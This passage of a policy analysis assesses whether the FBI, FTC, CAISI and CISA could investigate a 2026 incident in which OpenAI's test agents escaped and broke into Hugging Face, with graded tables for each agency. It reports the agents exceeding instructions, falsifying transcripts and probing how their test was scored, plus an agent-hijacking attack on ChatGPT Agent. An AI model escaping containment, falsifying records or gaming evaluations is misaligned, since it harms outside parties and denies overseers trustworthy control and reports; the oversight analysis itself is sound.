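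Those facts will be the ones that bear on guilt. The Justice Department's 2021 settlement with Boeing over the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people, included a public statement of facts. The statement described how two Boeing pilots deceived regulators about a flight control system, because that deception was the crime, but it did not try to fully explain the crashes. Prosecutors in an AI case would similarly have little reason to pay for retraining a model to learn which part of its training led to the break-in. Once they concluded that no person intended the break-in, they would probably close the case.

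A criminal inquiry also gives a company good reason to stop talking. Prosecutors can use its public statements against it, and its engineers may refuse to testify. Combs reports that Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, remarked after OpenAI's first announcement that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. OpenAI later published its technical report and let its researchers speak to METR and Redwood. Its lawyers might well have advised against both if a grand jury had been investigating. Civil cases create some of the same pressure. California's lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

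Supporters of a criminal inquiry can reply that no other process is as good at seizing evidence. METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for their data. FBI agents with a warrant could have copied the logs, the internal messages and probably the model itself, before any routine deletion and without OpenAI choosing what they saw. Anyone who lied to them would have committed a separate crime. This argument is persuasive for the questions about OpenAI's staff, which nobody outside the company has answered in public. But the agents would first have to convince a judge that there is probable cause to believe a crime occurred, and the doubts about intent make that harder. A grand jury subpoena doesn't require probable cause, but the company would then search for the documents itself.

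Investigators would also need people who can interpret the evidence they seize. The FBI has around 50 uses for AI, according to FedScoop, including facial recognition and sorting tips from the public. None of the uses FedScoop describes resembles reconstructing why hundreds of AI agents joined an attack. Prosecutors may share grand jury material with other government staff who help them enforce criminal law, so they could borrow specialists from the Commerce Department's testing center. A warrant would let them copy a model, but they would still need enough computing power to run it. It is uncertain whether a court could order the developer to rerun it for them. The Justice Department made a comparable demand in 2016, when it sought to make Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but it withdrew the request before the courts settled the question.

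### The result on the six requirements

The FBI and the Justice Department fully meet one requirement, compulsory process. They could establish much about a developer's conduct if they chose to, but their authority extends only as far as the evidence of a crime, and they have not shown that they can do the technical work. This does not refute Arnold and Llerena's claim.

| Requirement | Grade | Reason |
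|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Partly met | The law covers internal tests and unreleased models, but only where there may have been a crime |
| Notice of incidents | Not met | The FBI depends on reports from victims, the press or the developer |
| Preservation of evidence | Partly met | Destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a crime, but developers have no standing duty to keep logs |
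| Compulsory process | Met | Grand juries can compel documents and testimony, and courts enforce their subpoenas |
| Expert access | Partly met | A warrant can cover systems and models, but the FBI has no publicly known team for analyzing a frontier model's behavior |
| Published findings | Partly met | Facts emerge only through charges, a trial or a settlement, and grand jury evidence otherwise stays secret |

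## How far do the Federal Trade Commission's powers reach?

The FTC can act against a developer without proving that anyone intended a break-in, whereas a criminal case would probably fail for lack of that proof. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes this as the first official US enforcement action to examine AI agents that escape control. The FTC is the existing agency most likely to disprove Arnold and Llerena's claim.

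### What Section 5 prohibits

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It applies to most businesses, with exceptions such as banks and genuine nonprofits. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, but the company that builds and sells its models operates for profit, so the FTC has authority over it.

To show deception, the FTC must identify a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decisions. It does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. If a developer told customers that it ran dangerous tests in sealed environments while its staff knew that agents were getting out, it could have violated Section 5 even if no customer was harmed.

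A practice can be unfair without involving a misleading claim. Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act on some near misses as well as past harm.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on how the deception test applies to slanted AI answers. The FTC argues that developers have led people to expect the most accurate output their systems can produce, so a company that secretly trains a model to distort facts for ideological reasons deceives its users. Under the proposal, technical errors alone do not count as deception, and companies may still restrict outputs to prevent cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The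 Suppression Of Accuracy*.

The proposal would not be binding and gives little guidance on break-ins, but it shows how broadly the current FTC reads the word "deceptive". National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* notes that the agency includes implied claims, half-truths and cases where only a "significant minority" of consumers are misled. Lawyers could apply the same reasoning to what developers imply about safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

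### How the FTC obtains evidence

The FTC investigates possible Section 5 violations mainly with civil investigative demands, which Section 20 of the FTC Act authorizes. The commissioners first pass a resolution that allows compulsory process on a subject, and one of them then signs each demand. In November 2023 they passed a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI, so staff do not need a new vote for every AI inquiry.

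A civil investigative demand from the FTC must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. It can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony, and the FTC can send it to anyone who may have relevant information, including a witness it has no power to sue. A recipient can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, but the FTC's rules make these petitions public, which discourages some companies from filing them. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand.

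Under Section 6(b), the FTC can also order companies to file written reports about their business, conduct, practices and management, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking any law. *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court case behind the modern test for agency subpoenas, concerned an FTC order for such reports. The Court was willing to uphold the order even if the agency had acted out of "official curiosity".

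The FTC usually uses 6(b) orders to study an industry. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their AI investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, how they test and monitor the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to MLex's *US FTC begins probe of AI-powered chatbots under wide-ranging 6(b) authority* (2025). On October 28, 2026, it sent orders about personalized pricing to nine airline, ride-sharing and food delivery companies. The FTC keeps each group below ten partly because a federal paperwork law requires agencies to get clearance from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more recipients. Frontier developers are few enough to fit under that limit.

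Recipients of the pricing orders had 45 days to respond before the FTC could go to court, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026). The Act's fine for ignoring an order is less than $1,000 a day, so the FTC depends on the court to make a large company comply.

Section 6(b) is the best legal basis for arguing that the FTC already has a mandate to look into AI incidents. The agency could order every frontier developer to explain how it isolates its tests and to list each time an agent escaped, even if no consumer had suffered harm. But the companies would write the answers themselves. Section 6(b) does not let the FTC question an engineer under oath, and the agency has used it to study industries rather than to reconstruct a single event.

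The two powers also differ in how much they let the FTC publish. Section 21 of the Act exempts material obtained through a civil investigative demand from public records requests. The FTC can use the material in court and share it with Congress and with other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality, but generally cannot publish it without the company's consent. After a Section 6(b) study, the FTC may publish a report as long as it leaves out trade secrets and confidential business information. The 2024 study of AI partnerships produced a staff report about a year later. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, found the report useful but objected to a section in which the staff speculated about effects on competition.

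### The 2026 investigation

The investigation probably began before the Hugging Face breach became public. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it had been running for "weeks" by September 30 but also that it began before OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, which would make it more than two months old. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, cites an Associated Press report that it had been running for "months". An unnamed senior FTC official said that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the breach made the matter more urgent.

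On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its stock market debut to investors, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

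FTC spokespeople have confirmed the main steps, but several details come only from people whom reporters did not name.

| Detail | Who provided it |
|---|---|
| The investigation exists and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and others | An FTC spokesperson, September 30 |
| The FTC plans to seek information from METR | An unnamed senior FTC official |
| The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | An FTC spokesperson, in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* |
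| Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, with the contents described above | One unnamed source |
| Anthropic executives must testify | An FTC spokesperson, October 26 |
| People at other AI companies must testify too | The same spokesperson, who did not name them |

METR could be a valuable source of evidence for the FTC. The FTC probably could not sue METR, which is a nonprofit, but it can demand evidence from METR as a witness. A confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not normally excuse METR from handing over the private version of its report on the Hugging Face breach, so the FTC would not need to ask OpenAI for the findings the company kept out of the public version. But developers may let fewer outside researchers in if they expect the FTC to collect whatever the researchers see.

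Some have questioned whether politics influenced the choice of targets. Ferguson co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic has warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi writes that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the warning. The evidence for this is thin, because the FTC says people at other companies received similar demands and OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day.

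OpenAI has said that it will engage constructively with the FTC. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that, as of November 4, the agency had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. No complaint or settlement had become public by early December. At a Senate hearing on December 1, senators asked about Google's AI tools in schools, and Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, declined to discuss nonpublic investigations. President Trump has nominated him as a commissioner. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that only two of the commission's five seats are filled, both by Republicans, after Trump fired the two Democrats in 2025.

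### Would the Hugging Face breach violate Section 5?

A deception case would need a misleading claim. OpenAI never offered the public the research model behind most of the attack, so no customer bought it because of a promise. FTC lawyers would have to compare the company's broader statements about safety and security with what its staff knew from the warnings before the attack. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) predicted in July that regulators would make this kind of comparison. The reported demand for marketing materials alongside incident records fits such a case well.

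It would be harder to show that the claim mattered to consumers. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI isolates its hacking tests, but a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its servers probably does. The case would be about whether OpenAI misled its customers, and the break-in at Hugging Face would mainly be evidence that the claim was false.

Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can also enforce public commitments, such as those leading developers made at the White House on September 29. If a developer promises the public an external audit and then skips it, the FTC can treat this as deception. These commitments came too late for the FTC to use them in responding to the July breach, and it would still have to show that they mattered to consumers.

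An unfairness case fits the facts of the breach more closely. Hugging Face and its users had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have opted out of it. It would matter little that the test was internal and the model unreleased, because the FTC has for years brought unfairness cases against companies with poor internal security, whatever product they sold.

The FTC would then weigh the injury against the benefits of OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI could say that hacking tests protect the public by revealing dangerous abilities before release. That is a good defense of testing, but the FTC would be judging the decision to run this test with these barriers. If better isolation would have cost little and left the results just as useful, the benefits of going without it were small. To judge that, the FTC would need someone who knows how hard such environments are to seal.

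The earlier warnings would help the FTC, as earlier break-ins did in its case against the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers broke into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from hundreds of thousands of guests. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's authority to sue over the company's poor security. It reasoned that, at least after the second break-in, Wyndham should have seen that a court might find its precautions inadequate. OpenAI's situation looks similar because it restarted its tests after agents had taken control of an internal system, although that earlier incident stayed inside the company.

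The consumer protection theory is weakest on consumer injury. Wyndham's guests were clearly consumers. The FTC has also treated small businesses as consumers, and a federal court accepted this in *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), but those businesses had signed equipment leases. Hugging Face is a large company that bought nothing from OpenAI in connection with the test. FTC lawyers would have a stronger argument if they could show injury to Hugging Face's users.

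In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court held a company responsible for a website that let fraudsters write checks on other people's bank accounts. The victims had never dealt with the company, so the FTC would not need to show that Hugging Face's users were OpenAI's customers. But the *Neovi* victims had lost money and time, and no public account of the Hugging Face breach confirms a loss to any individual.

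The FTC could argue that the breach was likely to injure users even if it did not, but courts have not always accepted this argument. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, because the FTC had alleged weak security without identifying anyone harmed by it.

Ferguson's own record may make a case against OpenAI harder to bring. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership, the FTC canceled the Rytr order in late 2025. The Hugging Face breach is different because OpenAI ran the agents itself and nobody misused its product. But OpenAI's lawyers could still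 quote Ferguson's demand for proof of injury.

Ferguson has also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could apply to AI developers, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. This theory fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, because OpenAI says it disclosed the breach publicly a day after it found the stolen credentials. It may fit other incidents better, some of which OpenAI and Anthropic took longer to report.

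These doubts matter less for an investigation than for a lawsuit. A demand about the Hugging Face breach would probably pass the *Morton Salt* test easily. The FTC could learn what OpenAI's staff knew even if it later lost in court or decided not to sue. But its lawyers might stop investigating once they concluded that no consumer had been injured, before anyone had worked out why the agents attacked.

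### Does the FTC have the experts?

The FTC created an Office of Technology in February 2023 with roughly a dozen people, whose backgrounds include security and software engineering, data science, machine learning and design. They help the agency's lawyers decide what information to request and understand what they receive. The FTC as a whole has been shrinking, and Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that he planned to reduce it to about 1,100 employees. There is no public sign that the agency has a team experienced in training or testing frontier models.

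A dozen technologists can help write a 50-page demand, but analyzing the answers would be a much bigger job, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. The FTC can hire outside experts, as it often does for litigation, but most of the people best qualified to do this analysis work for developers or for organizations such as METR, which is itself a potential witness.

The agency's data security record is more encouraging. It has brought more than 80 cases since the early 2000s, and most ended in settlements. Its lawyers know how to use a company's emails and forensic reports to trace a breach and find out who ignored a warning. An investigator would need to do similar work at OpenAI to learn why staff let the tests continue.

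One of those cases shows the risk of relying on others for technical evidence. In 2013 the FTC accused LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, of exposing patients' records on a file-sharing network. Much of the early evidence came from Tiversa, a cybersecurity company that had tried to sell LabMD its services. A former Tiversa employee later testified that the company had fabricated evidence of how far the file had spread. The FTC's administrative judge found Tiversa's evidence unreliable and dismissed the case. The commissioners reversed him, but in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out their order because it required LabMD to have reasonable security without specifying what that meant. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents falsified some of the transcripts, so the FTC would need people who could check them.

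The FTC has also brought an unfairness case over an AI system. In 2023 it accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition to flag suspected shoplifters without properly testing its accuracy. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed or confronted innocent customers. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology. To make this case, the FTC had to show that the company took poor precautions and that customers were harmed as a result, but not why the software confused one face with another. A case against OpenAI could likewise succeed without the FTC establishing what in the model's training led to the break-in.

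The FTC has investigated OpenAI before. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent the company. The FTC asked about false statements ChatGPT made about real people, the data and methods OpenAI used to train its models, and a March 2023 bug that showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. More than three years later, the FTC has published no findings, and no complaint or settlement is known to have followed. The FTC may have closed the inquiry or folded it into later work, and it usually does not have to announce either. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from the leaked questions.

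Ferguson's public comments also raise a concern about technical expertise. On September 25 he said that reviews of audit trails had shown AI systems carrying out the instructions they had been given, but METR and Redwood found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had exceeded their instructions. The difference hardly matters for liability, because a company can be responsible for its tool either way, but it matters a great deal for prevention. Investigators who assumed that the agents were following instructions would look for a bad instruction and might never examine how the agents were trained.

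### How the FTC measures up

The FTC has the necessary jurisdiction and power to compel evidence, which nearly disproves the part of Arnold and Llerena's claim about mandate. However, no statute requires it to investigate AI incidents, and its staff do not appear able to establish the technical facts of a breach like Hugging Face's on their own.

A settlement could give the FTC more power than the grades below suggest. The agency's orders often last 20 years and can require a company to keep records, report incidents and pay for outside assessments. But they would bind only the developer that settled.

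| Requirement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Met | Section 6(b) covers a developer's practices, including internal tests, without a suspected violation; a lawsuit still needs deceived or injured consumers |
| Notice of incidents | Not met | No FTC statute requires developers to report AI incidents to it |
| Preservation of evidence | Partly met | A developer must keep relevant records once it expects an inquiry, but has no standing duty to keep logs |
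| Compulsory process | Met | Civil investigative demands compel documents and testimony where there may be a Section 5 violation, and courts enforce them |
| Expert access | Partly met | The FTC can demand copies of logs and other files and hire experts, but it has few technologists and no clear right to run models on a developer's systems |
| Published findings | Partly met | It may publish a Section 6(b) report or file a complaint, but it can also close an investigation without explanation |

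## Why can the government's own AI testing center not compel a developer?

No statute gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, power over a company, so it sees only what developers agree to show it. CAISI has a team that can analyze a frontier model's behavior, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased models. The FBI and the FTC can force a developer to produce evidence, but neither is known to have such a team.

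### A center that Congress did not create

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". The latest name, CAISSI, gave the center no new powers. It follows from an order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an article about NASA's response to it.

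CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has developed measurement methods and technical standards since 1901. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop AI standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but did not authorize it to demand anything from developers. The Commerce Department founded the center without a separate act of Congress, so a later secretary could also rename and reorganize it without one.

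After the World Trade Center towers collapsed, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which gave NIST the power to investigate building failures. When a failure kills many people, or could have, NIST can send in a team, inspect the site and the records, and subpoena witnesses. It must then publish a report. NIST's AI center has no such power, so if an AI agent escapes from a test, the center can only ask the developer to explain what happened.

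### What the voluntary agreements allow

The center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

The agreements let government staff test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses every hacking request. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

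The developer decides which models to submit, how early to submit them and whether to remove the safeguards, and it can stop cooperating without a legal penalty. NIST's description mentions no duty to report incidents, keep logs or let the government question employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. None of the next three agreements was with Meta.

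### The June 2026 executive order

Trump almost signed a stronger version of the June 2 order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, he rejected a draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the signed order made only one substantive change to that draft, cutting the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

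Section 3 of the White House order describes a review process for new models. Agencies first develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, lead this work. The NSA's director then decides whether each model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

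A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The process is voluntary. Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Trump could have tried to require reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but the order does not mention that law.

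Developers may still feel pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials will use the review to impose "soft mandates". The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which is a much stronger form of pressure than anything in the order. Informal pressure may persuade a developer to submit a model for testing, but it is a poor way to obtain employees' internal messages, because a company can refuse without defying a legal demand.

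The order does not name CAISI. It mentions NIST's director only as one of the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, through the commerce secretary. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful role, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

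The agencies had until August 1 to produce the tests and the voluntary framework. A framework for testing models before deployment seems to exist, since CNA reported in October that CAISI plays a role in it. Outsiders cannot judge how well it works, because the tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified. The order included no new funding.

The framework would probably not have exposed the danger behind the Hugging Face breach. The 30 days of access come before a developer shares a model with outside partners, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model that powered most of the attack. Even if CAISI or the NSA had received that model, under the framework they would have measured its hacking ability, which OpenAI was already doing when the agents escaped.

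### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An inquiry with the same computing cost as METR and Redwood's, about $400,000, would use 4% of CAISI's budget, excluding salaries.

The center's web page doesn't list a staff count, but its budget sets a rough upper limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. CAISI can therefore probably support fewer than 40 people from its own budget.

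Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release and only with developers' consent. Levi and colleagues describe its role as "more institutionalized" than CAISI's, though still voluntary. The comparison shows that with eight times the budget, CAISI could hire many more specialists and run much larger tests, but would still need a developer's permission to begin.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House asked its director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director and was still doing both jobs in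 November. The Associated Press also reports other departures but does not say how many.

### Federal pay and hiring rules

In March, CAISI invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026), but federal pay rules make it hard to attract them. The top regular salary for most career federal employees in 2026 is $197,200, and NIST's pay system has the same ceiling. With special approval, an agency can pay around $250,000 for a critical post. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise research jobs with salaries above $300,000, and their employees also receive shares that can be worth far more.

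Conflict-of-interest law poses another problem, especially for investigators. Federal employees may not work on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher who came from OpenAI would normally have to sell any OpenAI shares or stay out of an inquiry into the company. Agencies can hire noncitizens only in limited circumstances, which excludes many AI researchers who work in the United States. Classified work requires a security clearance, which can take months to get.

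Some people accept lower pay for public service. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, joined the AI Safety Institute in 2024 as head of AI safety. The UK institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, close to the American ceiling, and has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its experience suggests that the number and stability of jobs matter too. CAISI's treatment of its April director probably hurts recruitment more than the pay cap does, at least among people at Anthropic, who have the experience CAISI needs but could reasonably fear that the White House would hold their former employer against them.

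The government could get around some of these limits for a single investigation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, which can keep paying them. The June order also expands hiring through the US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies, but only for cybersecurity specialists. These specialists could help trace a break-in, though few are likely to have trained a frontier model.

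### Would closeness to the White House help?

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times. The White House also had the center take down its announcement of the May agreements.

The halt has not been complete. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. The center also published guidance in the autumn on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, according to a NIST news list. Neither publication shows how an American developer's new model performed.

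Control of the center has been moving toward the White House since about April, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to help manage it. In October, CNA cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

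Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organization, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An investigation would increase the political pressure, because investigators might have to report that a developer the White House favors was careless, or that one it dislikes was not.

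Supporters of the move reply that an obscure Commerce Department office has little influence, and that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This argument is sensible for a center that advises the president on which models are dangerous, but weaker for an investigator, because an investigator's findings are useful only if people believe that nobody edited them.

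So far the critics have better evidence. The White House reportedly removed a director and stopped public reports while CAISI still formally answered to the Commerce Department, so moving it back there would not make it independent. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and no statute protects the center's director or guarantees that its reports will be published.

### Is testing a model the same skill as investigating a company?

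CAISI's published work shows considerable technical skill. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws looked harmless at first, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was controlling and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

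CAISI has also studied Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. It evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

CAISI's article on cheating in agent evaluations is closer to what happened at OpenAI. It describes agents that scored well by looking up answers online or exploiting gaps in a test instead of using the skill the test was meant to measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues to how their test was scored. Staff who have learned to spot cheating in transcripts would already have useful skills for examining that evidence, and CAISI could probably also rerun a model under different conditions if a developer supplied it.

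Testers have advantages that investigators lack. They choose the tasks, record every step and can repeat the run if something goes wrong. Investigators have to rely on logs that somebody else kept, which may have gaps or falsified entries, as OpenAI's did. Methods for examining agents are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only an agent's final answer, such as whether it booked the right flight, and could miss serious mistakes along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

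The larger difference is that an investigator would also have to establish what OpenAI's staff knew and did. CAISI's published work is about models and security practices, and it gives little sign that CAISI's staff have experience questioning witnesses or comparing an executive's account with internal emails. The center could borrow lawyers for this more easily than the FTC could borrow people who understand frontier models, but those lawyers still could not issue subpoenas while working for CAISI.

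CAISI's relationship with the industry is another obstacle. NIST calls CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Developers share unreleased models with CAISI partly because they expect help rather than blame, and they might share less if the same staff could later investigate them. A legal right of access would end CAISI's dependence on developers' goodwill, but promoting the industry would still be in tension with reporting its failures.

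CAISI's current work on incidents mostly aims to help others respond to them. *AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 presentation by two NIST staff members (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), describes NIST's task under the administration's AI Action Plan, which is to work with industry so that standards and response plans cover AI. A March report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review, found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring incidents (NIST, 2026). The autumn guidance on incidents in training and testing, where the Hugging Face breach began, could lead developers to keep better records. However, NIST describes its AI guidelines as voluntary, and a developer that ignores them breaks no law.

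The government's role may shrink further if developers hire their own examiners. After a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force in early December, the companies were due to have outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what government testing is for if the companies arrange their own. A developer can limit what CAISI sees or stop working with it, just as it can with its own auditors, so government testing by CAISI does not avoid that weakness of private audits.

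### The result on the six requirements

CAISI does not fully meet any of the six requirements. It has much of the expertise that Arnold and Llerena had in mind, at least for establishing technical facts, but it lacks the mandate. Bills now before Congress would give legal powers to CAISI or the Commerce Department.

| Requirement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Not met | NIST's statutes cover AI research and voluntary standards, but do not authorize inquiries into a developer's conduct |
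| Notice of incidents | Not met | Developers have no duty to report incidents to CAISI |
| Preservation of evidence | Not met | CAISI can recommend that developers keep records but cannot require it |
| Compulsory process | Not met | CAISI cannot issue subpoenas or other binding demands |
| Expert access | Partly met | It has staff who can test frontier models, but only developers that agree give it access |
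| Published findings | Partly met | It may publish but need not, and the White House has restricted its public reports |

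## What can cybersecurity, trade, securities and product regulators demand?

CAISI has staff who can analyze a frontier model, but it cannot make a developer hand one over. The regulators responsible for critical infrastructure, defense supplies, securities and road vehicles can all issue binding demands, though Congress wrote their powers for purposes other than investigating AI developers.

### The cyber incident reporting law

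The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps federal agencies and industries such as energy, banking and healthcare defend their computers. It has mostly relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require companies in many industries to report serious attacks to CISA.

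That duty is not yet in force because Congress left its details and start date to a rule that CISA has not yet finalized. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. So neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had to report anything under CIRCIA in July.

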